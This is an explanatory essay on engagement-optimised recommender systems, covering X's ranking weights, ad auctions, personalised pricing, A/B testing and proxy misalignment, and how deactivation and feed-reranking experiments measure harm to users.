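# Present Harms from Engagement Optimisation and Behavioural Prediction

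## How feeds, ads and prices are chosen by predicting behaviour

Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show people according to how likely it is to make them click, watch, reply or come back. It is one use of behavioural prediction, which means using data about a person to estimate what they will do next. Social media companies use these predictions to order their feeds, advertising systems use them to pick ads, and some online sellers use similar predictions to set prices or discounts. Engineers train machine-learning models to make the predictions from patterns in records of what people did before, so nobody has to write down what each user likes.

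Billions of people scroll every day through feeds chosen by predicting their behaviour. *Better Feeds*, an expert report on recommender systems (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), describes how critics have linked these feeds to damage to young people's well-being, fraud and political polarisation. The same claims appear in arguments about whether AI risk is a present or future concern. Assessing them requires knowing what the systems compute. Twitter (now X) offers the best view, because it published much of its ranking code in March 2023.

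### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, an engineering post by the company, describes how the For You feed selected a handful of tweets for each user from the roughly 500 million posted each day in 2023. A first pass, which used little computing power, drew about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. For followed accounts, a model estimated how likely the user was to interact with each author, and the system included more posts from authors with high estimates. To find strangers' posts, the software looked at what the user's contacts and people with similar tastes had engaged with. It also placed users and posts in some 145,000 overlapping communities and looked for posts close to the user's interests.

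Twitter then ranked the candidates with a neural network of about 48 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The network used thousands of facts about each candidate, its author and the user to estimate the probability of each of ten kinds of engagement. A formula combined these probabilities into a single score for each candidate, which determined its place in the list. Filters then adjusted the list for balance and variety, and a last step added ads and suggestions of accounts to follow. Twitter ran this sequence about 5 billion times a day, and each run took under a second and a half on average.

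Other large platforms work in much the same way. In the general version that Moehring and colleagues describe, moderation first removes items that break the rules, followed by candidate generation, ranking, and re-ranking for secondary aims such as avoiding repetition. A chronological feed skips nearly all of these steps and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, which makes it a useful comparison for a ranked feed. The ranking algorithm, which scores and sorts items, is only one part of what users encounter. They also encounter platform features such as notifications and endless scroll, and the posts that other people write.

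### The scoring formula

Call the predicted probability of each action *p* and the weight that the platform gives that action *w*. The score of a post for one particular user is then

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*p*₁₀

Social Media Today listed eight of Twitter's 2023 weights, and PostEverywhere, a marketing-software vendor, reproduces the two negative ones from Twitter's documentation.

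| What the model predicts the user will do | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reply, with the post's author then engaging with the reply | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and reply or like | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
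| Ask to see less of this, or block or mute the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

To illustrate the effect of such weights, suppose a feed counts only likes and replies, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a barbed remark about a parking scheme, and the model predicts a 2% chance that a particular user will like it and an 8% chance that they will reply. Post B is a photograph of a harbour, with a predicted 10% chance of a like and 1% chance of a reply from the same user.

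- Post A scores 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.82.
- Post B scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20.

The remark ranks first with about four times the photograph's score, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. If likes and replies each had a weight of 1, the photograph would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.10. The remark ranks first when a reply counts for more than about 1.14 likes, and the ratio is far higher in every known set of weights from Twitter or X. With the 2023 values, the remark (A) would score 1.09 and the photograph (B) 0.185.

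The negative terms limit how far a formula of this kind favours provocation. At the 2023 weights, a predicted chance of a little over 1.2% that this user would ask to see less of such posts would be enough to rank the parking remark below the harbour post, as would a chance of about one in 400 that the user would report it. The formula therefore favours posts that draw replies from people who seldom go on to hide or report them.

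*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities in the sum, which are forecasts, from the weights, which express the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. A large weight can also compensate for an action's rarity, and replies are much rarer than likes. If a typical post had a 2% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply (invented figures again), the 2023 weights would turn these into 0.010 and 0.0135, which are nearly equal. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, finds this reason in X's own comments: rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The walk-through also explains that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will act, rather than the likes or reports a post has already collected, so it is a common mistake to think that one report cancels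 hundreds of likes.

Platforms also change their weights often. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that the code did not contain the formula. Because the weights changed so often, Twitter stored them separately and had to publish them separately. Li and Gao report that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. A like stayed at 0.5, so a reply counted ten times as much as a like, as in the invented example. The marketer Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, has since logged five successive values for "not interested" in a thread called *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the end of November. His log is informal, but it fits Narayanan's point that any published table is soon out of date.

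The model that predicts engagement has changed more than the formula that turns its predictions into a score. X's 2026 documentation describes a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, built on the company's Grok language model. It still outputs probabilities of engagement, and the score is still a weighted combination of them. Meta has told investors that it is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) quotes this statement as a sign of where the industry is going. The audit covered X's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines of code, and found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. Outsiders therefore know the general form of the calculation well but only some of its details. The parts that filter and rank posts were among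 the hardest to inspect.

### Logging the response and retraining

After showing the feed, the app records which posts the user liked, replied to, hid or scrolled past. These records become training data. Training compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the network's parameters so that its estimates for similar cases are closer. If the model had given posts like A an 8% chance of a reply and 12% of viewers replied, training raises the estimate towards 12%, and the score of the next such post rises from 0.82 towards 1.22. Twitter retrained its ranking network continuously.

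This creates a feedback loop, which is harder to understand than a formula. Logs record reactions only to posts the feed showed, so a kind of post that starts with a low estimate is rarely shown and gathers little evidence that could correct the estimate. Engineers counter this by deliberately showing some untested posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. People who notice that replies bring them readers also start writing posts to attract replies, which changes the pool of posts the feed chooses from.

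For the same reason, a post's score doesn't show how many people it will reach. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. The actual effect could be smaller or larger, depending on the user and the post, and only an experiment inside the company could measure it.

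### The ad auction

Ads reach the feed by a separate route. Each time a slot comes up, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Under the usual rule, the platform computes for every ad

total value = bid × predicted chance of the action + quality

and shows the ad with the highest total. The action is whatever the advertiser wants, perhaps a click, an app installation or a sale. Quality is the platform's estimate of how good or bad an experience the ad will give, and it can draw on how often people hide similar ads.

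When a platform is paid for an action such as a sale, it can expect to earn the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of that action each time it shows the ad. Suppose a bicycle shop bids 20 dollars for a sale, and the user has a predicted 0.2% chance of buying. Showing the shop's ad once is worth 4 cents. A mobile game bids only 3 dollars for an installation, but the user has a predicted 2% chance of installing it, so showing its ad once is worth 6 cents. If the ads are of equal quality, the game wins. If the platform expects the game's ad to annoy people and marks it down by 3 cents, the bicycle shop wins.

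An advertiser does not fully control who sees its ad. The advertiser sets the outer limits of the audience, such as adults in one city, and the platform's auction then selects people within those limits who are predicted to be likely to act on the ad. This second step is called ad delivery. The predictions can draw on activity outside the app as well as clicks inside it, because many websites carry small tracking programs that report visits back to the platform. The auction formula does not measure whether the product is worth having, so a scam competes on the same terms as a legitimate product unless the quality term or a separate check catches it.

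### Predicting what a buyer will pay

Sellers can use the same technique to set prices. Economists call the most a buyer would pay for something the buyer's willingness to pay. Sellers never see this amount, but with enough data they can estimate the chance that a particular person will buy at each of several prices. The most profitable price to offer is the one where the profit on a sale, multiplied by the chance of making it, is highest.

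Suppose an item costs the seller 20 dollars and could be priced at 40 or 60 dollars. The model gives the first shopper a 90% chance of buying at 40 and a 30% chance at 60. The expected profits are 18 and 12 dollars, so the seller offers 40. The second shopper, who has searched for the item three times this week from an expensive phone, has a 95% chance of buying at 40 and an 80% chance at 60. The expected profits are 19 and 32 dollars, so the seller offers 60.

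Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to set the price or offer that person gets. It differs from ordinary price changes that apply to everybody, such as an air fare that rises as the seats fill up. Surveillance pricing can also work through coupons, since sending a coupon to only some shoppers gives them a lower price. A seller with perfect predictions could charge each buyer the most they would pay, but real estimates are less accurate. Whether buyers as a group lose depends on who gets the lower offers.

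### Advertising revenue and A/B tests

Most large social platforms have a financial reason to target engagement, because they charge users nothing and rely on advertising for income. That income is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends, times the ads shown per minute, times the income per ad. If a feed shows an ad every two minutes and earns half a cent from each, ten more minutes a day from one user bring in 2.5 cents. From a hundred million users, they bring in 2.5 million dollars a day. Where advertisers pay by the click, clicks also bring in income directly. Moehring and colleagues add that engaged users leave more data, which improves ad targeting and makes further engagement more valuable.

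The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, lists meeting users' needs and widening the range of what they see as possible targets, alongside engagement and time spent. Platforms can combine these targets, and in practice they tend to choose the mix by A/B testing. A company splits users at random into two groups, gives one the current version of the product and the other a changed version, and compares the groups on a chosen measure. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond random noise comes from the change.

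Suppose a team wants to know whether its ranking formula should give a reply a weight of 10 or 12. It tries the new weight on a million users for two weeks, finds that they spend 0.5% more time in the app, and adopts it. Another team tests a brighter notification badge, and a third tests playing the next video automatically. Each change is small, and nobody has to decide that the product should be hard to stop using. But if every test uses the same metric, the product drifts towards whatever raises that metric, in its buttons and notifications as well as its ranking.

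The choice of measure and the length of the test therefore matter a great deal. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms test ranking algorithms for retention, or whether people come back, which is a longer-term measure than clicks. They also cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. A two-week test cannot detect whether users grow tired of a product over a year. To detect that, a company needs a holdout group, a set of users it exempts from changes for a long period. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to maintain such groups for at least 12 months, and they observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

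### Proxies, preferences and misalignment

Platforms cannot directly observe whether scrolling did a person any good, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want, as watch time does for satisfaction. Some proxies are better than others. A comment by itself is ambiguous because people comment on posts they love and posts they loathe, whereas an answer to "was this worth your time?" is fairly clear. But few people fill in surveys, so platforms have much less of this clearer data than they have data on scrolling.

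Economists draw a related distinction between revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Engagement optimisation relies on revealed preference. According to Milli and colleagues, the ranking treats engagement with a post as an indication that the user wants to see it. This is often correct, since somebody who watches cooking videos to the end every night probably likes them. But a person can also read a quarrel to the end and later wish she hadn't. Stated preferences are also imperfect, because people give answers that flatter them and are poor at predicting what they will enjoy, so neither kind of preference is automatically the true one when the two disagree.

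Misalignment is a term from AI research for an AI system pursuing something other than what its designers or users want. Whether it describes a feed depends on whose wants are considered. A feed that maximises watch time and keeps people up an hour later than they would choose on reflection is misaligned with its users, but it may be fully aligned with a company that wanted watch time. If so, the problem is a conflict of interest between a firm and its customers, of a kind much older than machine learning. A case closer to what worries AI researchers is a company that wants people to still value the service in five years, uses weekly watch time as the proxy, and ends up with a feed that slowly drives them away, which nobody involved wanted. The two cases can look identical from the outside because the formula and the logs would be the same.

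## What counts as harm when people keep using the product

Here, a feed harms the people who keep returning to it if it leaves them worse off than they would be under a stated alternative, called the baseline. Whether the feed counts as harmful can therefore depend on which baseline is chosen.

### Harm and its baselines

In an invented example, a single number measures how well a month goes for a user named Ana. With her present feed, which is ranked for engagement, her month scores 63.

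| Alternative | Ana's score in it | The present feed by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | 60 | 3 better |
| Same platform, chronological feed | 66 | 3 worse |
| Same platform, ranked by what she says was worth her time | 70 | 7 worse |

The platform benefits Ana, but its ranking harms her. A company that cites the top row and a critic who cites the middle row may agree on every fact. Which row matters depends on the decision. Ana needs the top row if she is thinking of deleting her account, while a legislator who wants to give everyone a chronological option needs the middle one.

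"No platform" is also ambiguous. Ana might leave while her friends stay, and then she misses the invitations they post there. Or the platform might disappear for everybody, and her friends would send their invitations some other way. Most research measures only the first case.

Common complaints about feeds include offence and regret, which often accompany harm in this sense but are distinct from it. Offence is displeasure at what one sees. A user who finds a post disgusting and scrolls past may be no worse off by the evening, but if a month of such posts leaves her anxious, they have harmed her. Regret is a judgement people make afterwards, and it can be wrong. People may regret an evening of videos that gave them a rest they needed, or sleep badly for a year because of their phones and never make the connection.

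A product can violate people's rights without making their lives worse. A company that sells a user's location history without permission violates her right to privacy even if the buyer deletes the file unread. An ad system that shows a well-paid job mostly to men treats women unequally, including those who would never have applied. A survey showing that users are happy doesn't excuse either violation. Some losses also fall on people who don't use the product, such as a student who misses a party because the invitations went out on a platform where she has no account.

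### The objection from choice

Hundreds of millions of people open these apps every day without anyone making them. That fact is the basis of the most common defence of the industry:

1. People return to these products freely.
2. If people freely return to a product, it benefits them.
3. So the products do their users no net harm.

Economists reason this way about bread and cinema tickets, and they are usually right to. People can also use the argument to defend themselves against critics who simply dislike how they spend their free time.

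The opening premise is true in that an adult can delete an account in a few minutes. It is less true when a school or sports club makes all its announcements on one platform, and people disagree about how much a strong habit limits a person's freedom. We don't need to settle that disagreement here, because anything that makes someone's return to the product less free also makes it weaker evidence of benefit, the subject of the next premise.

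Under that premise, revealed preference is a reliable guide to what is good for people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) disputes this with a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a long-run self, and the long-run self's preferences count as the person's real ones. Even though the platform in the model aims only to serve its users, it can go wrong because it infers what they want from behaviour that is partly impulsive.

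The fact that people keep using a product shows that it benefits them only if they know roughly what it does to them, they can act on that knowledge, and the alternative they are turning down is the right one to compare it with. Economists have run experiments that bear on each condition.

### What Facebook users asked for and how they felt afterwards

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen people to stop using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports one run on Facebook in the four weeks around the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers first asked 2,743 users for the smallest sum they would accept to stay off Facebook for those weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer for each person. Anyone whose sum was below the offer received the full offer for staying off, and everyone else kept Facebook and got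 nothing. Users therefore had a reason to answer honestly, since anyone who exaggerated might miss an offer they would have liked.

The median answer was $100. The mean was $180 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble US Facebook users, and almost a fifth of participants wanted more than $500. A defender of the objection from choice could treat these figures as sufficient evidence.

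Nearly all the offers, however, were either $102 or nothing, assigned at random. This allowed a fair comparison among the 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102. The 580 offered $102 were to quit, and they were off Facebook about 90% of the time, according to checks of their profiles. The other 1,081 carried on as usual. Quitting freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone.

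Those who quit scored 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on an index of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Happiness, for example, rose by 0.12 points from an average of 4.47 on a seven-point scale. Allcott and colleagues put the overall gain at 25 to 40% of what self-help courses and therapy achieve, and at about a third of what they would have estimated from the raw correlation between Facebook use and well-being in the same sample. People who quit reported no clear improvement when daily text messages asked how they felt at that moment, and a later trial around the 2020 election found a smaller gain. They also knew less about the news, by 0.19 SD, and their political views were less polarised, by 0.16 SD.

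About 80% of the people paid to quit Facebook said that quitting had been good for them. Yet many had demanded a substantial sum to do it, which suggests that they had misjudged what Facebook did for them. To measure this, the researchers asked everyone, once before the break and once after it, how much they would want to be paid for a further four weeks off. Compared with the control group, those who had quit lowered their price by $14 to $18, or up to 14%, so they still valued Facebook at most of their original price. Most of them also went back to it. One week after the trial, 11% were still off Facebook, compared with 3% of the control group, and after nine weeks the figures were 5% and 2.5%.

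The two measures lead to different conclusions, and Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear which should take priority. The measures may capture different things. A person can feel calmer without Facebook and still have good reason to pay for a support group or pictures of her nieces. One participant said they felt more content during the break, while another, who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people they liked.

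Prices are also less reliable than they seem. The same paper cites a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the median respondent would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but wanted $59 a month to give it up. The trial's comparison also left out everyone who had asked for $102 or more, who may well have had the most to lose. The trial therefore shows that willingness to return overstates the benefit somewhat. It does not show that Facebook harmed its users on balance, and it cannot isolate the effect of the ranking because people gave up the whole platform.

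### Use that people would rather cut

People can also know that an app takes too much of their evening and keep opening it anyway. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment designed to measure how much use is of this kind. They use economists' definition of addiction, which combines habit formation, meaning that use today increases use tomorrow, with a self-control problem, meaning that people plan to cut down and then fail to do so. Habit alone need not be bad, since practising an instrument can also become a habit.

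About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether this use was habit-forming, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from it over three weeks. The paid group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

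To test for self-control problems, the study let some participants, again chosen at random, set their own daily limit for each app, starting the next day. A person with no self-control problem has no use for such limits, but 89% of this group set them without being paid to, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

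The researchers then modelled how people decide how long to spend on these apps, using the experimental results to estimate the strength of habit and temptation. They calculated that without the temptation, people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. More than half of that reduction depends on the model, since the limits themselves cut use by only 22 minutes a day. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

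Compared with having the same apps and better self-control, this overuse is a harm, but on average a small one. Allcott and colleagues value the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users. That is less than 28 cents per hour of excess use. The figure is low because the extra time was still worth something to people, though less than what they would have preferred to do. The bonus group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

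These numbers come from adults with an average age of 34, before short videos came to dominate many feeds. The researchers also walked participants through setting their limits, so a hard-to-find button in a settings menu would have less effect. However, the estimate of overuse rises when they reweight the sample to match the US population.

The experiment is also relevant to A/B tests that use time spent as the measure of success. People enjoy some features so much that they would set aside more time for them when planning their week. Other features hold people's attention in the moment, but the same people would block them in advance if they could. Both kinds can increase time spent, so these tests can't distinguish between them.

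### Products that users wish did not exist

Both of those experiments priced or changed one person's use while friends and colleagues carried on as before. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, changed the baseline. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. These are the average answers from users:

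| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| I quit and the others stay | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| I quit and others on campus are also asked to quit | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus quits, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The top and bottom rows can both be true. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. She would pay $24 to have that campus, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would cost her a further $55, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. A student who keeps the app is sensibly choosing −$24 over −$79, and she may have excellent self-control and know exactly what TikTok does to her. Her continued use shows that using TikTok is better for her than being left out. It is a mistake in the objection from choice to treat this as proof that she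 is better off because TikTok exists.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Students who did not use the apps lost out too, and 83% of those without TikTok and 56% of those without Instagram would pay something for students on their campus to quit. Companies have an incentive to make life worse for people who stay away, because doing so can gain them users. TikTok, for instance, does not show comments to people without an account.

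It is unclear how far to trust the dollar figures. According to an early version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the final samples held 291 and 230 users. A campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students. In the trial's registry entry, Bursztyn (2025) describes the design as a "hypothetical-valuation survey", although a lottery could select some students to quit for real. People can easily express disapproval when a payment is unlikely to fall due. However, Instagram respondents put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

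When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology or a quirk of the wording is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though a dislike of social media in particular might. The answers are also not fully consistent. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

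The study still seriously weakens the second premise, because one well-documented case of people sensibly using a product that leaves them worse off is enough to do so. TikTok on these campuses is a good candidate. Instagram is a weaker one, because the average loss was small and fewer than half of its users put a negative value on it. Neither result necessarily applies to a 50-year-old who uses Facebook to sell furniture.

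### What users gain, and a fair account

A defender of the platforms can accept all this and reply that users also gain, perhaps far more than they lose. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent figures in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*. They surveyed 19,923 American users between 2021 and 2023, and backed the questions with real payments for some of them. On average, people valued a month of access at $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Across all US users, each platform's value comes to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year. The $20.3 billion lost to poor self-control looks modest by comparison, and Allcott and colleagues themselves warn that overuse does not imply harm overall.

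But these valuations also come from people who imagine leaving while everyone else stays, so they include whatever users would pay to avoid being left out. The students, for example, valued TikTok at $55 but also wanted it gone. The totals are therefore good evidence that users would lose a great deal if they left individually, but poor evidence of how much better off the country is for having the platforms.

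A fair account would measure gains and losses from the same baseline and include people who never signed up. It would consider what replaces the time spent on the product, since an hour away from a feed may become an hour of television. It would also show how the effects are distributed. If nine users each gain 10 units of benefit and a tenth loses 60, the group is 30 better off, so a finding of "no net harm" would be true but would leave out the serious harm to the tenth user. Violations of rights should be kept out of this sum, because a benefit to one user does not give a company permission to sell another's medical searches.

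A platform can greatly benefit its users overall and still rank posts badly. Users mostly have to accept the feed as it is or leave, and they can't choose how much likes and replies count in the ranking. If Ana rates her feed 63 and her best alternative 60, she will stay, but that doesn't show that the platform couldn't have given her a feed she would rate 70. Finding out whether a different ranking would be better requires comparing feeds directly or asking users which posts they wanted, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

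### The contented user

The hardest case is a person with no complaint. Tom joins a video app to learn carpentry. Over two years, a ranking system trained on what keeps him watching leads him to videos claiming that most doctors are frauds, with supplement advertisements in between. He now believes the videos, spends $150 a month on supplements and is content. He wants no time limits and would pay nothing to see the app disappear. Every method described so far would count him as a satisfied customer. The two-selves model does not help much either, because it takes the long-run self as the standard, and Tom's long-run self has changed.

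His spending is the easier half to judge. If a pharmacy sells the same capsules for $60, he is $90 a month worse off than if he had bought them there, whether or not he finds out. If the capsules do nothing, he has lost nearly the whole $150, less whatever comfort they give him. In both cases the baseline is something he could have done with the same money, and being content doesn't change how much he paid.

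Changes in Tom's views are harder to judge. If the standard is what he believed two years ago, every book that ever changed a reader's mind counts as harmful, and if it is what he believes now, any steering thorough enough to leave him pleased with the result is acceptable. A better test is whether he would stand by his new opinions after learning how the videos reached him, including which rebuttals the ranking left out because he tended to skip them. This test is still imperfect because the steering may have shaped his answer. There is also no unsteered Tom to compare him with, because without the app his brother-in-law and the local paper would have influenced him instead.

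A measured change in someone's opinions is evidence of influence, but it does not by itself show harm. If a user skips treatment for his blood pressure as a result, the harm is easy to show. If he has only changed his mind about taxes, a critic would have to show that someone deceived him, or that he or somebody else is worse off for it.

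## How researchers find out what a system caused

Researchers can't observe the same person over the same month both with and without a feed, so they find out what the feed caused by comparing people, places or periods that differ in their exposure to it. They can draw conclusions only about the difference they compared.

### The arithmetic of a trial

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 users of a video app. They ask 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to quit for a month and ask the rest to continue as usual. Afterwards everyone rates their well-being on a 100-point scale. The group asked to quit averages 64 points, and the other group averages 60. The 4-point difference is called the intention-to-treat effect because researchers compare people by what they were asked to do, whether or not they did it.

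In this trial, 85% of each group did as they were asked. So 85% of the first group quit the app, but so did 15% of the second, a difference of 70 percentage points. Suppose that the request affected well-being only by getting people to quit, and that nobody would have done the opposite of what they were asked whichever group they were in. Then the whole 4-point difference in well-being comes from the 70% of people whose behaviour depended on the request, known as compliers. The average effect on them is 4 ÷ 0.70, or about 5.7 points.

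It might seem simpler to compare everyone who quit with everyone who didn't. A breakdown of the same invented trial shows what goes wrong:

| Type of person | Number in each group | Average score if asked to quit | Average score if asked to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits either way | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| Does as asked | 700 | 65.7 | 60 |
| Keeps using the app either way | 150 | 50 | 50 |

The people who quit average 67 points and the people who stayed average 57. That 10-point gap is nearly twice the real effect, because the people who quit unprompted were happier to begin with and the people who ignored the request were less happy. Random assignment put similar numbers of each type in both groups, and regrouping people by what they did removes that balance. The trial also can't show how quitting would affect people who keep using the app even when asked to quit, and they may be the people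 a worried parent is thinking of.

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's scores spread. If the SD here is 20 points, the 4-point difference is 0.2 SD. Assuming normal distributions, a random person from the treated group would score above a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

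An effect of that size is hard to notice in one person but can matter across a population. If doctors treated scores below a fixed cutoff as a sign of depression, and 10% of people scored below it, raising everyone's score by 0.2 SD would cut that share to about 7%. An average gain of 0.2 SD could also mean that one person in five gained a full SD and the others gained nothing.

Detecting small effects also requires large trials. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid people to stop using AI. It recruited 625 participants to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, allowing for a fifth to drop out. A trial of that size would usually miss a true effect of 0.1 SD, and would tend to detect one only when chance had inflated the estimate.

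### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments, like the one on Facebook in 2018, compare a whole platform with whatever people do instead. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tracked some participants' phone use in two trials before the 2020 US election. Other apps took up about three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, so the Instagram trial compared Instagram with other apps much more than with life offline.

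Few people agree to take part in such trials. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 of them, about one in 530, ended up in the main sample. The researchers can reweight the sample to match all users on age or politics, but not on traits they never measured, such as a long-standing wish to quit.

Attrition, or participants dropping out, can distort the comparison. If the people who hate being offline stop answering surveys, those who remain will make quitting look better than it was. About 10% of the Facebook sample missed the final survey, which is fairly low, but people in the quitting group were about two percentage points more likely to complete it. The researchers' checks suggested that this made little difference.

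Participants also know whether they have quit. Someone who is paid $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks and then asked how happy she has been can guess what the researchers are looking for. To reduce this problem, Allcott and colleagues also paid the control group to quit, but only for the first week, so both groups knew they were in a quitting study. The trial therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

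The payments may affect people's mood too. In the AI trial, people who stayed off AI earned an $80 bonus, while the control group got $5.71. Most of these studies also rely on self-reports. It is useful to know that a person says she "often" felt anxious in the past month, but her answer depends on memory and isn't a diagnosis.

### Changing the feed

To study the ranking by itself, researchers can give some users a chronological feed while others keep the ranked one. Both groups keep their friends, ads and notifications. But people tend to spend less time with a chronological feed, as Twitter's own experiments found, so the difference between the groups reflects both what they saw and how long they looked. Chronological order also isn't neutral, since Moehring and colleagues point out that it rewards spam-like behaviour by showing the most frequent posters most often. Even if users fare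 equally well with both feeds, a third kind might be better.

A company can switch feeds for thousands of people without telling them what changed. Outside researchers have to get users to change their feed settings themselves, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did on X, or work with the company. In the Meta partnership that produced the 2020 trials, the independent academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But they depended on Meta for data, and most of the minor departures from their published plan came from changes in what data was available.

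Browser extensions let researchers re-order a live feed without the platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how an extension intercepts posts before they reach the page, edits or rearranges them, and displays the result. Researchers can use this method to isolate the effect of one kind of content. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid posts above a set level of toxicity from randomly chosen users for six weeks without restricting their access to the platforms. Because the control group can install the same extension, participants find it harder to work out which group they are in. The extension can also show survey questions as posts in the feed, as in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), so people answer while scrolling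 instead of weeks later.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of this kind, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed in the traits they measured.

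The extension worked only on desktop computers, though most people scroll on phones. A participant who scrolled for ten minutes at her desk and fifty on her phone received only a sixth of the full exposure. Hiding or adding posts also changes the rest of the feed. Some of the tested rankings replaced political posts with posts from accounts that users did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that users may have missed the posts that were removed. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because authors would start to write for it. That is plausible, but a trial that changes only what participants see cannot test it.

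### Harms that build up or outlast the feed

Most quitting trials last one to three weeks. In CSMaP's *testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, a study planned for 23 countries and more than 8,000 people, researchers ask participants to cut their screen time for two weeks. Suppose an app lowers a teenager's well-being by half a point every month, and quitting restores it at the same rate. After two years she is 12 points down. In a one-month trial, people like her who quit regain half a point, and those who keep using the app lose another half. The researchers find a difference of 1 point, which is correct for the month but only a twelfth of the total loss.

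If the damage outlasts the use, a trial that asks people to stop using a product may find no effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, imagine asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would forget hardly any vocabulary, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. A short trial can even suggest the opposite of the true effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week study could make smoking look healthy.

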